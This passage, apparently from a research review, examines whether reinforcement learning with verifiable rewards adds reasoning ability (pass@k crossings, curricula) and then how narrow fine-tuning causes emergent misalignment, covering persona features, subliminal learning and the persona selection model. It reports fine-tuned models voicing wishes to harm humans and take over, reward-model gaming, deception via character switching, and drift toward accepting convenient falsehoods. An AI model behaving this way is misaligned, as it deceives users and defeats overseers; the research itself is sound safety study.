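where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about $-0.38$. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (in practice a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. The reward then gives the model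 nothing to learn from that problem.

A solution the model never samples earns no reward. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, training would need an average of about 12,500 such groups to get one correct answer.

### Pass@k

Researchers test what a model can solve with many attempts using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

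$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

Pass@1 is $p$, the success rate on a single attempt. If $p$ is 2%, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%, so pass@256 is about 99.4%. If reinforcement learning then raises $p$ to 80%, pass@1 rises by 78 points and pass@256 by only about 0.6, so the model becomes far more useful without solving any problem it couldn't already solve in 256 attempts.

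Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and after training it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K's word problems to AIME, an American competition. The largest $k$ was 128 for most sets and 1,024 for the two smallest.

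The trained models did better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them on every set as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one set, the largest base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues found similar reversals in programming and in problems with images, although most of those comparisons started from models that already had some post-training.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. As training continued, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

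| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had failed on only one of these. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not teach new ways of reasoning. They also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they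 checked only two problems.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, had a different result. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every $k$ tested. Since distillation is also fine-tuning, this counts against the view that fine-tuning in general can't add abilities the base model lacked. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe applies to a model that learns only from its own samples.

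They attribute this to the pretrained prior, which they call a "double-edged sword". A model would almost never find a correct solution among all possible texts without the prior, but the prior also makes the model mostly sample the kinds of solutions it already knows. When the model tries something unusual, the result is likely to be nonsense and get no reward.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model, since their longest run was 450 steps. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of 8, slightly improved results at large $k$. They also suggest that better exploration, or practice in environments where a model can act repeatedly and see the results, might lead to new strategies.

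### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

A model can sometimes get a high pass@k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, and their pass@1024 would be about 64%. A base model that gives many different answers has more chances to guess correctly than a trained model that keeps repeating one, so it could score higher at large $k$ without reasoning better.

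Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The pattern remained after they removed 12 AIME problems that looked guessable. Programming results are more reliable, because a lucky guess will rarely pass a full set of tests. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though the hand-checked samples are small.

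The limit on answer length can also distort the comparison, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong and starting models run out more often. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. For the model DeepScaleR, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with support at 32,000.

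Chen Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. There was no clear evidence that the other two, with 7 billion weights, fell behind in up to 128 attempts. In a separate experiment on 3,000 problems, all four versions of a small model trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. So the base model does overtake some trained models, but less generally than the original curves suggested.

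On average, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on hard problems. But for 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The effect varied widely, even between two AIME problems that the starting model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

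### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied to the crossing result with ProRL (2025), which continued reinforcement learning for much longer. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they hold that prolonged training expands the range of problems the model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model.

A separate report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), gives gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles from prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-weight model. To keep the training stable, the developers penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The gains show that long training can help a great deal, but not whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

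The ProRL model is one of the two small models that fell behind in Chen Yang's test on competition problems. The loss was small, and the test doesn't refute the claim for other subjects. The starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the "base model" in this comparison was not fresh from pretraining.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the results. They pretrained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, then trained them with GRPO, using a reward for naming the right digit. Further training on the common digits reduced pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised it at first, but it later fell as the networks forgot the common ones. Networks that started from random weights did not lose coverage. Networks pretrained on more uneven data took longer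 to learn the rare digits.

On this account, long training teaches a model new things in every subject but also causes forgetting. Pass@k rises on logic puzzles that the starting model can barely solve, because there is little to forget, but in mathematics, where the model is already good, the losses can hide the gains. Nguyen and colleagues also found that RLVR hardly changed the features of language models, whose outputs stayed close to a linear approximation around the starting weights. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's final outputs without reshaping how it represents errors in arithmetic. Both findings support the ceiling argument's first step for ordinary RLVR runs, but they don't rule out new features in longer ones.

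*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence for both sides from one small model. The researchers found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts, the base model solved all 29. But continuing training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the researchers ignored formatting errors.

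### Help from a teacher

If the model never samples a correct solution, a developer can supply a few. Cai and colleagues did this in three rounds. In each round, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They chose 20 problems of about this difficulty, had a teacher write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

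The experiments covered five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, tested on AIME and a larger set of mathematics problems. Compared with the starting models, plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the curriculum-trained models solved 226. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 that their starting models had solved.

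However, some of the scores look too low. Cai and colleagues report pass@256 scores of 23.3% and 12.2% for Qwen3-8B on two years of AIME. In another paper, the base version of the same model reached 68.3% over four years that include those two. The test settings may have prevented models from finishing or formatting their answers. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish or format them.

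*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a second study of training with a teacher, suggests that the gain isn't only an artefact. It tested a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on 90 AIME problems. Pass@256 was 57.8% before training, 60.0% after plain GRPO and 70.0% after training with a teacher's guidance. Plain GRPO therefore increased coverage slightly here rather than reducing it.

Both studies support the sampling limit, since the help consisted of solutions from outside the model. They are evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to reach such solutions, but they don't show that reinforcement learning alone often finds what the model would never write. *Select and Improve* (2026) also found, in a controlled setting, that the results of reinforcement learning depended on what the model had already learned. Researchers first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, then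 used reinforcement learning. Models taught only one strategy improved on some problems and then stopped improving, while the model taught both learned to choose the right one.

### Composing simpler skills

A model could also learn to solve long problems by getting better at the individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Training on single steps doesn't require the model to sample a full solution, and if this training raises each success rate to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

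To test this, Wang and colleagues invented algebraic systems with unfamiliar rules, so that models could not have memorised the answers in pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations. The models began to solve problems they had previously failed every time. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models got worse at some skills, including some single operations.

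Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, though they concede that reinforcement learning may not have added any new knowledge. Whether Yue and colleagues would agree depends partly on $k$, the number of attempts allowed. A solution with probability 0.24% has about a 27% chance of appearing in 128 attempts and 92% in 1,024, so if $k$ is large enough, the base model in the five-step example counts as already able to solve the problem.

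The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable matters less for longer problems. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would solve a twenty-step problem about once in 29 billion attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. It would be odd to say that the first model already had the ability in any useful sense. Reinforcement learning on solvable parts can therefore extend what a model can do in practice well beyond what its developers could have sampled at the start, provided that the model can recognise and combine the parts.

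### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places in an answer where reinforcement learning helps. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights using GRPO, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write answers and, at each position, compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they used the base model's choice.

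The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised pass@1 to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points.

No simple rule could replace those later choices. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave a success rate of only 14.7%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but most of the replaced tokens were ordinary words, and forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its success rate to 4.5%. Trying to imitate reinforcement learning by making the base model favour its more probable answers also brought no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model had apparently learned which choice to make in a particular context.

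Four per cent of the tokens also amounts to many replacements. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250, and every replacement affected what the base model wrote next.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. The trained model's choices are thus useful even for problems it no longer solves by itself, perhaps because the base model's variety helps to find other routes. Zhang and colleagues concede that this does not prove reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written, which a finite number of attempts cannot establish.

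### From hard mathematics to good conduct

A base model produces most of the conduct developers want from an assistant far more readily than it solves a competition problem. Pretraining text contains many examples of polite, honest and cautious behavior, and a short prompt was enough to make a base model refuse most harmful requests. Even without such a prompt, about 31% of the responses from Qi and colleagues' Llama base model were harmless, though some may have been incoherent. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight responses would include both harmless and harmful responses, so reinforcement learning could reward the harmless ones. The range of what the base model can already produce therefore matters much less for ordinary conduct than for hard mathematics. It could still matter where good conduct requires a rare ability, such as spotting a subtle danger in a technical plan.

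Pass@k is less reassuring when one bad response can do serious harm. If training reduces the rate of a harmful response from 2% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one in 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 2.5%, but a million similar requests would still produce about 100. The sampling limit also makes these remaining harmful responses hard to remove. When all eight responses in a group are good, their advantages are zero, just as when all are bad. At a rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 1,250 contains a harmful response to penalise. Developers can raise that share if they can find prompts that make the harmful response more likely.

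Good conduct is also harder to check than arithmetic. Developers often use a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's judgments of a response. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward model must score texts unlike any in its training data, and that these texts differ more from that data as reinforcement learning changes the assistant. An assistant could therefore learn to get high scores from the reward model in ways its developers would not approve of.

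The effects of training are more uncertain in situations that training never included. Wang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since practice on single operations carried over to longer problems, but each step in those problems followed rules that the model had practised. Chen Yang's two AIME problems are a reason for caution, because a model's starting success rate didn't predict that training would help with one and ruin its performance on the other. An assistant rewarded for admitting mistakes in conversation might or might not admit them after deleting a customer's files as an agent. Results from mathematics can't settle this, so researchers would have to reinforce a trait in some situations and test it in quite different ones, as OpenAI has done with beneficial traits.

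## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour everywhere

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, to write insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. None of the training examples showed how to behave in ordinary conversation, so the change must have come from the way the model generalised. If pretraining controls generalisation, its influence should be visible in this result.

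### Training on insecure code

In each training example, a user described a program and supplied code with a gap. The assistant filled the gap with a few lines that contained a security flaw, and didn't warn the user. In one example, an app for medical consultations, the assistant's code read patients' insurance details with a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

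Betley and colleagues then gave the model open-ended questions and remarks such as "I am bored". A second language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and separately for coherence, to distinguish harmful answers from garbled ones. According to Marks and colleagues, the fine-tuned model expressed desires to harm humans and take over the world. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) add in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that such a model can endorse extremist politics and misogyny.

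In the most informative control, the model trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the user's prompts explicitly asked for it. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant inserted the flaws when the user wanted working code.

Other researchers have since caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical and financial advice, partly because models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers. The harm varies with the questions asked. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. On a scale where 100 means harmless, its answers averaged about 68 on ordinary user questions, 48 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 22 on a harmfulness benchmark.

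To study where the harm spreads, Askin and colleagues wrote twelve sets of bad examples, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries), and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. For instance, when acting as tutors across subjects, models trained on bad tutoring were substantially more harmful than models trained on bad critiques.

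The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on good examples from almost any of the twelve sets brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, even when the task was different. This suggests that good behaviour may spread to other tasks at least as widely as bad behaviour does.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. They trained it on the GPT-4o base model's internal states as the model read pretraining documents, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples.

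To test whether a feature caused the misalignment, Miles Wang and colleagues raised or lowered it while the model wrote. Raising the feature with the strongest effect made the original model misaligned, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The pretraining documents that activated this feature most were quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), especially those that told the assistant to play a different character. They named it the "toxic persona" feature.

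The bad fine-tuning also made some features less active, which OpenAI examined in a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Raising some of these features again restored good behaviour, but lowering the same ones in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Weakening them is therefore probably not enough by itself to cause misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak characters, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rates of misalignment. They then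 searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text linked to the features that affected misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

These results support the ceiling argument's claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built. But a document that activates a feature did not necessarily create it. To show that it did, researchers would have to remove text featuring villains from the corpus, pretrain a new model and repeat the bad fine-tuning. The method is also biased towards features from pretraining, because an autoencoder trained on a base model describes a fine-tuned model using the base model's features and may miss new ones. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make them overrepresented in what researchers find.

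A simpler explanation is that the model forgets its safety training, as some chat models do after fine-tuning on harmless data. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, and it is hard to see why good chemistry answers would suggest a malicious character.

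Forgetting safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment. If it could, the model whose users asked for insecure code should also have become misaligned, since it had much the same training. Betley and colleagues also saw signs of emergent misalignment in a pretrained model, which had no safety training to forget. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the data.

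### Why a broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training reaches this narrow solution much less easily than a general one that changes the model's behaviour elsewhere too. Zhang and colleagues report comparing the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the data with only a small change to the weights, and stable if small disturbances to the weights don't make the fit much worse.

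A linear model with two features shows how efficiency can favour the general solution. Suppose a general feature for harmful speakers has a strength of 3 on every question, and a medical feature has a strength of 1 on medical questions and 0 on others. The model multiplies each feature's strength by a weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning uses one medical question with a target score of 1.

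Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the weights end at 0.3 and 0.1. The score on the medical question is then $3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as intended, but the score on every other question also rises to 0.9. A narrow solution exists, with weights of 0 and 1, but the weights must move more than three times as far to reach it.

Pretraining affects the result because it determines how strong the general feature is. If that feature's strength were 0.5 instead of 3, the score on other questions would rise only to 0.2. As in the earlier two-weight model, the developer can remove this dependence on pretraining by adding one example. If it is a non-medical question with a target of 0, only the narrow solution fits.

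Zhang and colleagues interpret emergent misalignment similarly. They suggest that a model does not learn where a new behaviour should stop unless its training examples are varied enough. They link this to Soligo and colleagues' findings on penalising KL divergence.

Changing the training schedule is a less promising remedy. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell while they trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They looked for runs that fitted the bad advice better than another run but behaved better elsewhere. On Betley and colleagues' 24 questions, the largest gap in behaviour between two such runs was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to about 4 points or less, so most of the apparent gain was noise. In general, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more misaligned it became.

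### Predicting harm from the earlier model

If the pretraining prior determines how misalignment spreads, researchers should be able to predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour from that of the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by scoring pretrained Qwen models' answers for harmlessness and comparing them, question by question, with answers from narrowly fine-tuned versions of the same models.

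The correlation averaged 0.30 on each of two question sets, one of 1,414 ordinary questions and the other of the harmfulness benchmark's 320 questions. It was statistically significant for three of five fine-tuned models on the first set and six of seven on the second. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores. The comparison may understate the connection, because pretrained models follow instructions poorly and many of their answers will be bad for that reason alone.

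Zhang and colleagues had more success using the models' internal states. They recorded the earlier model's state as it read each question, measured how strongly this state pointed in each of 150 directions, and fitted a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variation on questions not used in the fitting. Randomly shuffling the scores almost never produced results as good.

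This is considerable predictive power for a measurement taken before the harmful training. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, for two reasons. First, the range was the same whether the measurement used the pretrained model or the finished assistant, so the result doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of ordinary post-training. Second, the internal state contains information about the question's topic, and some questions offer more opportunity for harm.

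Askin and colleagues measured this opportunity by having a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer, without showing it any answers. Prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment after bad fine-tuning. It is easy to give plausible but ruinous financial advice, and difficult to summarise a passage of mathematics in a harmful way. A regression could reflect this difference between prompts without measuring anything about the model's inclinations.

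The fine-tuning data clearly matter as well. Different sets of bad examples led to different scores on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the scores would have been nearly the same if the model before fine-tuning had determined everything.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the change spreads by measuring how fine-tuning altered the model's internal state on the training and evaluation questions. The changes went in broadly similar directions. They were most similar for evaluation questions whose representations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, much as the spillover bound implies. At a middle layer, using the state at each question's last token, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer it explained only 26%.

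The existing representations thus seem to influence where a change spreads, while the training responses determine the kind of change. All the experiments on prediction and overlap used Qwen models and trained only small adapters, so the result may not hold for other models or for full fine-tuning.

### Changing what the model saw in pretraining

Askin and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing the pretraining data and keeping everything else the same. They used a small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt was a sequence of "steps". A step stood for an idea and could take many forms, just as people can express an idea in different words. The prompt's "domain" determined which steps could follow one another, and its "task" determined which of them the model should give as its answer.

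Every task had two acceptable answers, such as the last step in a sequence and the first. Askin and colleagues arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both and fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere. They then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain, and measured how much more often it gave misaligned answers in other domains.

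| Misaligned share of pretraining examples | Spread to other domains, easiest task | Spread to other domains, hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | between 15% and 18% | about 7% |
| 100% | between 15% and 18% | about 15% |

Pretraining on misaligned answers alone made little difference for the easiest task, but for the hardest it roughly doubled the spread of misalignment to other domains. The model also became more misaligned in the domain where it had the bad training, but this only partly explains the increase, because the spread relative to the effect in that domain rose from 20% to 37%.

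In a related experiment with six tasks, misalignment spread further when the model had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model may use the same computation in every domain for a task it has mastered, so a change in one domain affects them all. It may handle a harder task separately in each domain. If so, misaligned pretraining data might matter for hard tasks because it helps the model form a single way of producing the bad answer across domains, though the experiment did not test this.

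This is some of the clearest causal evidence that pretraining affects how later misalignment generalises, but the model was very different from a real assistant. It had no knowledge of villains, honesty or human intentions, and neither answer it could give was harmful. The lowest share of misaligned examples was nearly a third, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers made them very rare. Its main lesson may be that the effect of pretraining depends on the task, since even a model that had seen only misaligned answers in pretraining was not much more vulnerable on the easiest task.

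### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to Askin and colleagues' description of the research, students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had filtered the data to remove signs of the trait.

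A two-weight linear model shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose both weights start at zero and questions about owls have the input $(0,1)$, so only the second weight affects the answer. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's second weight by 2, which also raises its output on the unrelated input $(1,1)$ by 2. If the student learns to copy that output, gradient descent raises each of its weights by 1. The student's output on owl questions therefore rises by 1, half as much as the teacher's, though the student was never trained on one.

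How much of the trait the student picks up from the teacher depends on the data. If the student had copied the teacher only on the input $(1,0)$, it would not have changed, because the second weight does not affect that output. The shared starting point matters because it makes the teacher's fine-tuning the only difference between the two models. With different starting weights, the student would also learn to copy many unrelated differences, which could outweigh the trait.

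Askin and colleagues tested three ways of passing misalignment from a teacher model to a student model when both began as copies of the same assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated the teacher's responses. In off-policy distillation, it learned the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only scored the tokens in them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original assistant.

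| Training method | Student trained on varied ordinary prompts | Student trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Askin and colleagues elsewhere give the last of these figures as 28.0%. For the first and third methods, they used another model to filter misaligned responses out of the ordinary training data, so the students were not simply imitating openly misaligned responses. With off-policy distillation, even correct solutions from a mathematics dataset passed on some misalignment. Students that learned the teacher's token probabilities on those solutions gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

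The teacher also had more influence than the training text on where the student misbehaved. One Qwen student learned token probabilities from a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, but the training text was harmful medical tutoring written by another model. The student gave misaligned answers to only 5.0% of medical tutoring prompts, compared with 65.2% when the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring.

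Subliminal learning shows that the effect of training data depends on the weights the model starts with, so inspecting the data is not enough to predict what a model will learn. This doesn't show that pretraining set a limit, because the shared starting point in these experiments was a finished assistant and the teachers' misalignment came from fine-tuning. Subliminal learning can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on ordinary prompts, the students' behaviour returned almost to its original level.

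### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues try to explain these results with their persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about the assistant's character. A person who slips security flaws into someone else's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on such examples therefore makes the assistant more likely to have those traits, which then affect its answers to other questions.

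Marks and colleagues hold that a model still has a range of possible assistants after post-training, and that the context helps determine which one appears. This would explain why a prompt with many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests can make the model obey another. Their main claim is that the assistant's traits are a key influence on how the system behaves. They do not claim that the assistant is always consistent or that the model always stays in character.

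The first of their three kinds of evidence is generalisation. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model, trained to act like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first film when told that the year was 1984, the year that film is set.

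The second is everyday behaviour. Claude has explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and has told a customer that it would deliver goods in person wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common goal of AIs in stories about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal.

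The third comes from models' internal states. Besides the persona features, Marks and colleagues cite research that found a direction in these states that tracks how closely a model resembles a typical assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. In another study they cite, less than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

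The evidence that a model simulates a character is stronger from generalisation and internal states than from everyday behaviour, because any system trained mainly on human writing will sometimes use phrases that only make sense for a human. Critics argue that some human-like behaviour is unsurprising in a system that learned from human text and that developers selected for being useful to people.

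They also object that the persona selection model explains results after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if fine-tuning on it had produced a merely careless assistant, supporters could have said the model predicted that. The critics would find only surprising predictions made in advance convincing.

Repeated examples can outweigh the rarity of malicious programmers. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, but a malicious one is ten times as likely to write any given flawed example. After three examples the odds are even, and after six they favour malice by 1,000 to 1. The flaws in the training data were also often too blatant for ordinary carelessness. However, the persona selection model predicts the direction of the change in behaviour better than its size. By the same calculation, malice should be almost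 certain after thousands of examples, yet models trained on insecure code still answer most unrelated questions normally.

### Whether the character is all there is

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's goals belong to the assistant character, and describe a range of views. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view (named after a fictional monster), which holds that the underlying network has alien goals of its own and only plays the assistant. The other is the "operating system" view, which holds that the network merely runs a simulation and any goals belong to the characters in it.

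An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither the usual character nor its replacement would be lying, but the system would still deceive the user, and a developer who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

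One experiment suggests that post-training also affects how a model predicts users' words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude preferred, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the assistant's traits may have carried over into how it predicts other people. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the question.

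Using much more reinforcement learning could make the characters a model learns in pretraining less important. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play Go at a superhuman level, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect greatly expanded post-training to create more opportunities for this. But adapting an existing character may remain the easiest way for a network to fit its training. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they did not measure this.

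The AI 2027 scenario describes a gradual change instead. Developers first train an honest, helpful assistant, then train it heavily to complete difficult tasks. The assistant keeps its identity, but its idea of honesty changes until it no longer counts a convenient falsehood as a lie. If that happened, developers would be less and less able to predict the model's behaviour from the characters it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining would limit alignment less, but the finished model would not necessarily be safer.

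### Inoculation prompting

The control group in the insecure-code experiment also suggests a remedy. Developers who have to train on examples of bad behaviour can write prompts that explicitly ask for that behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting. In the Bayesian model, a malicious assistant and an obedient one are about equally likely to write insecure code when a user requests it, so the example barely changes the odds between them. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns acting rather than bullying from playing a bully in a school play.

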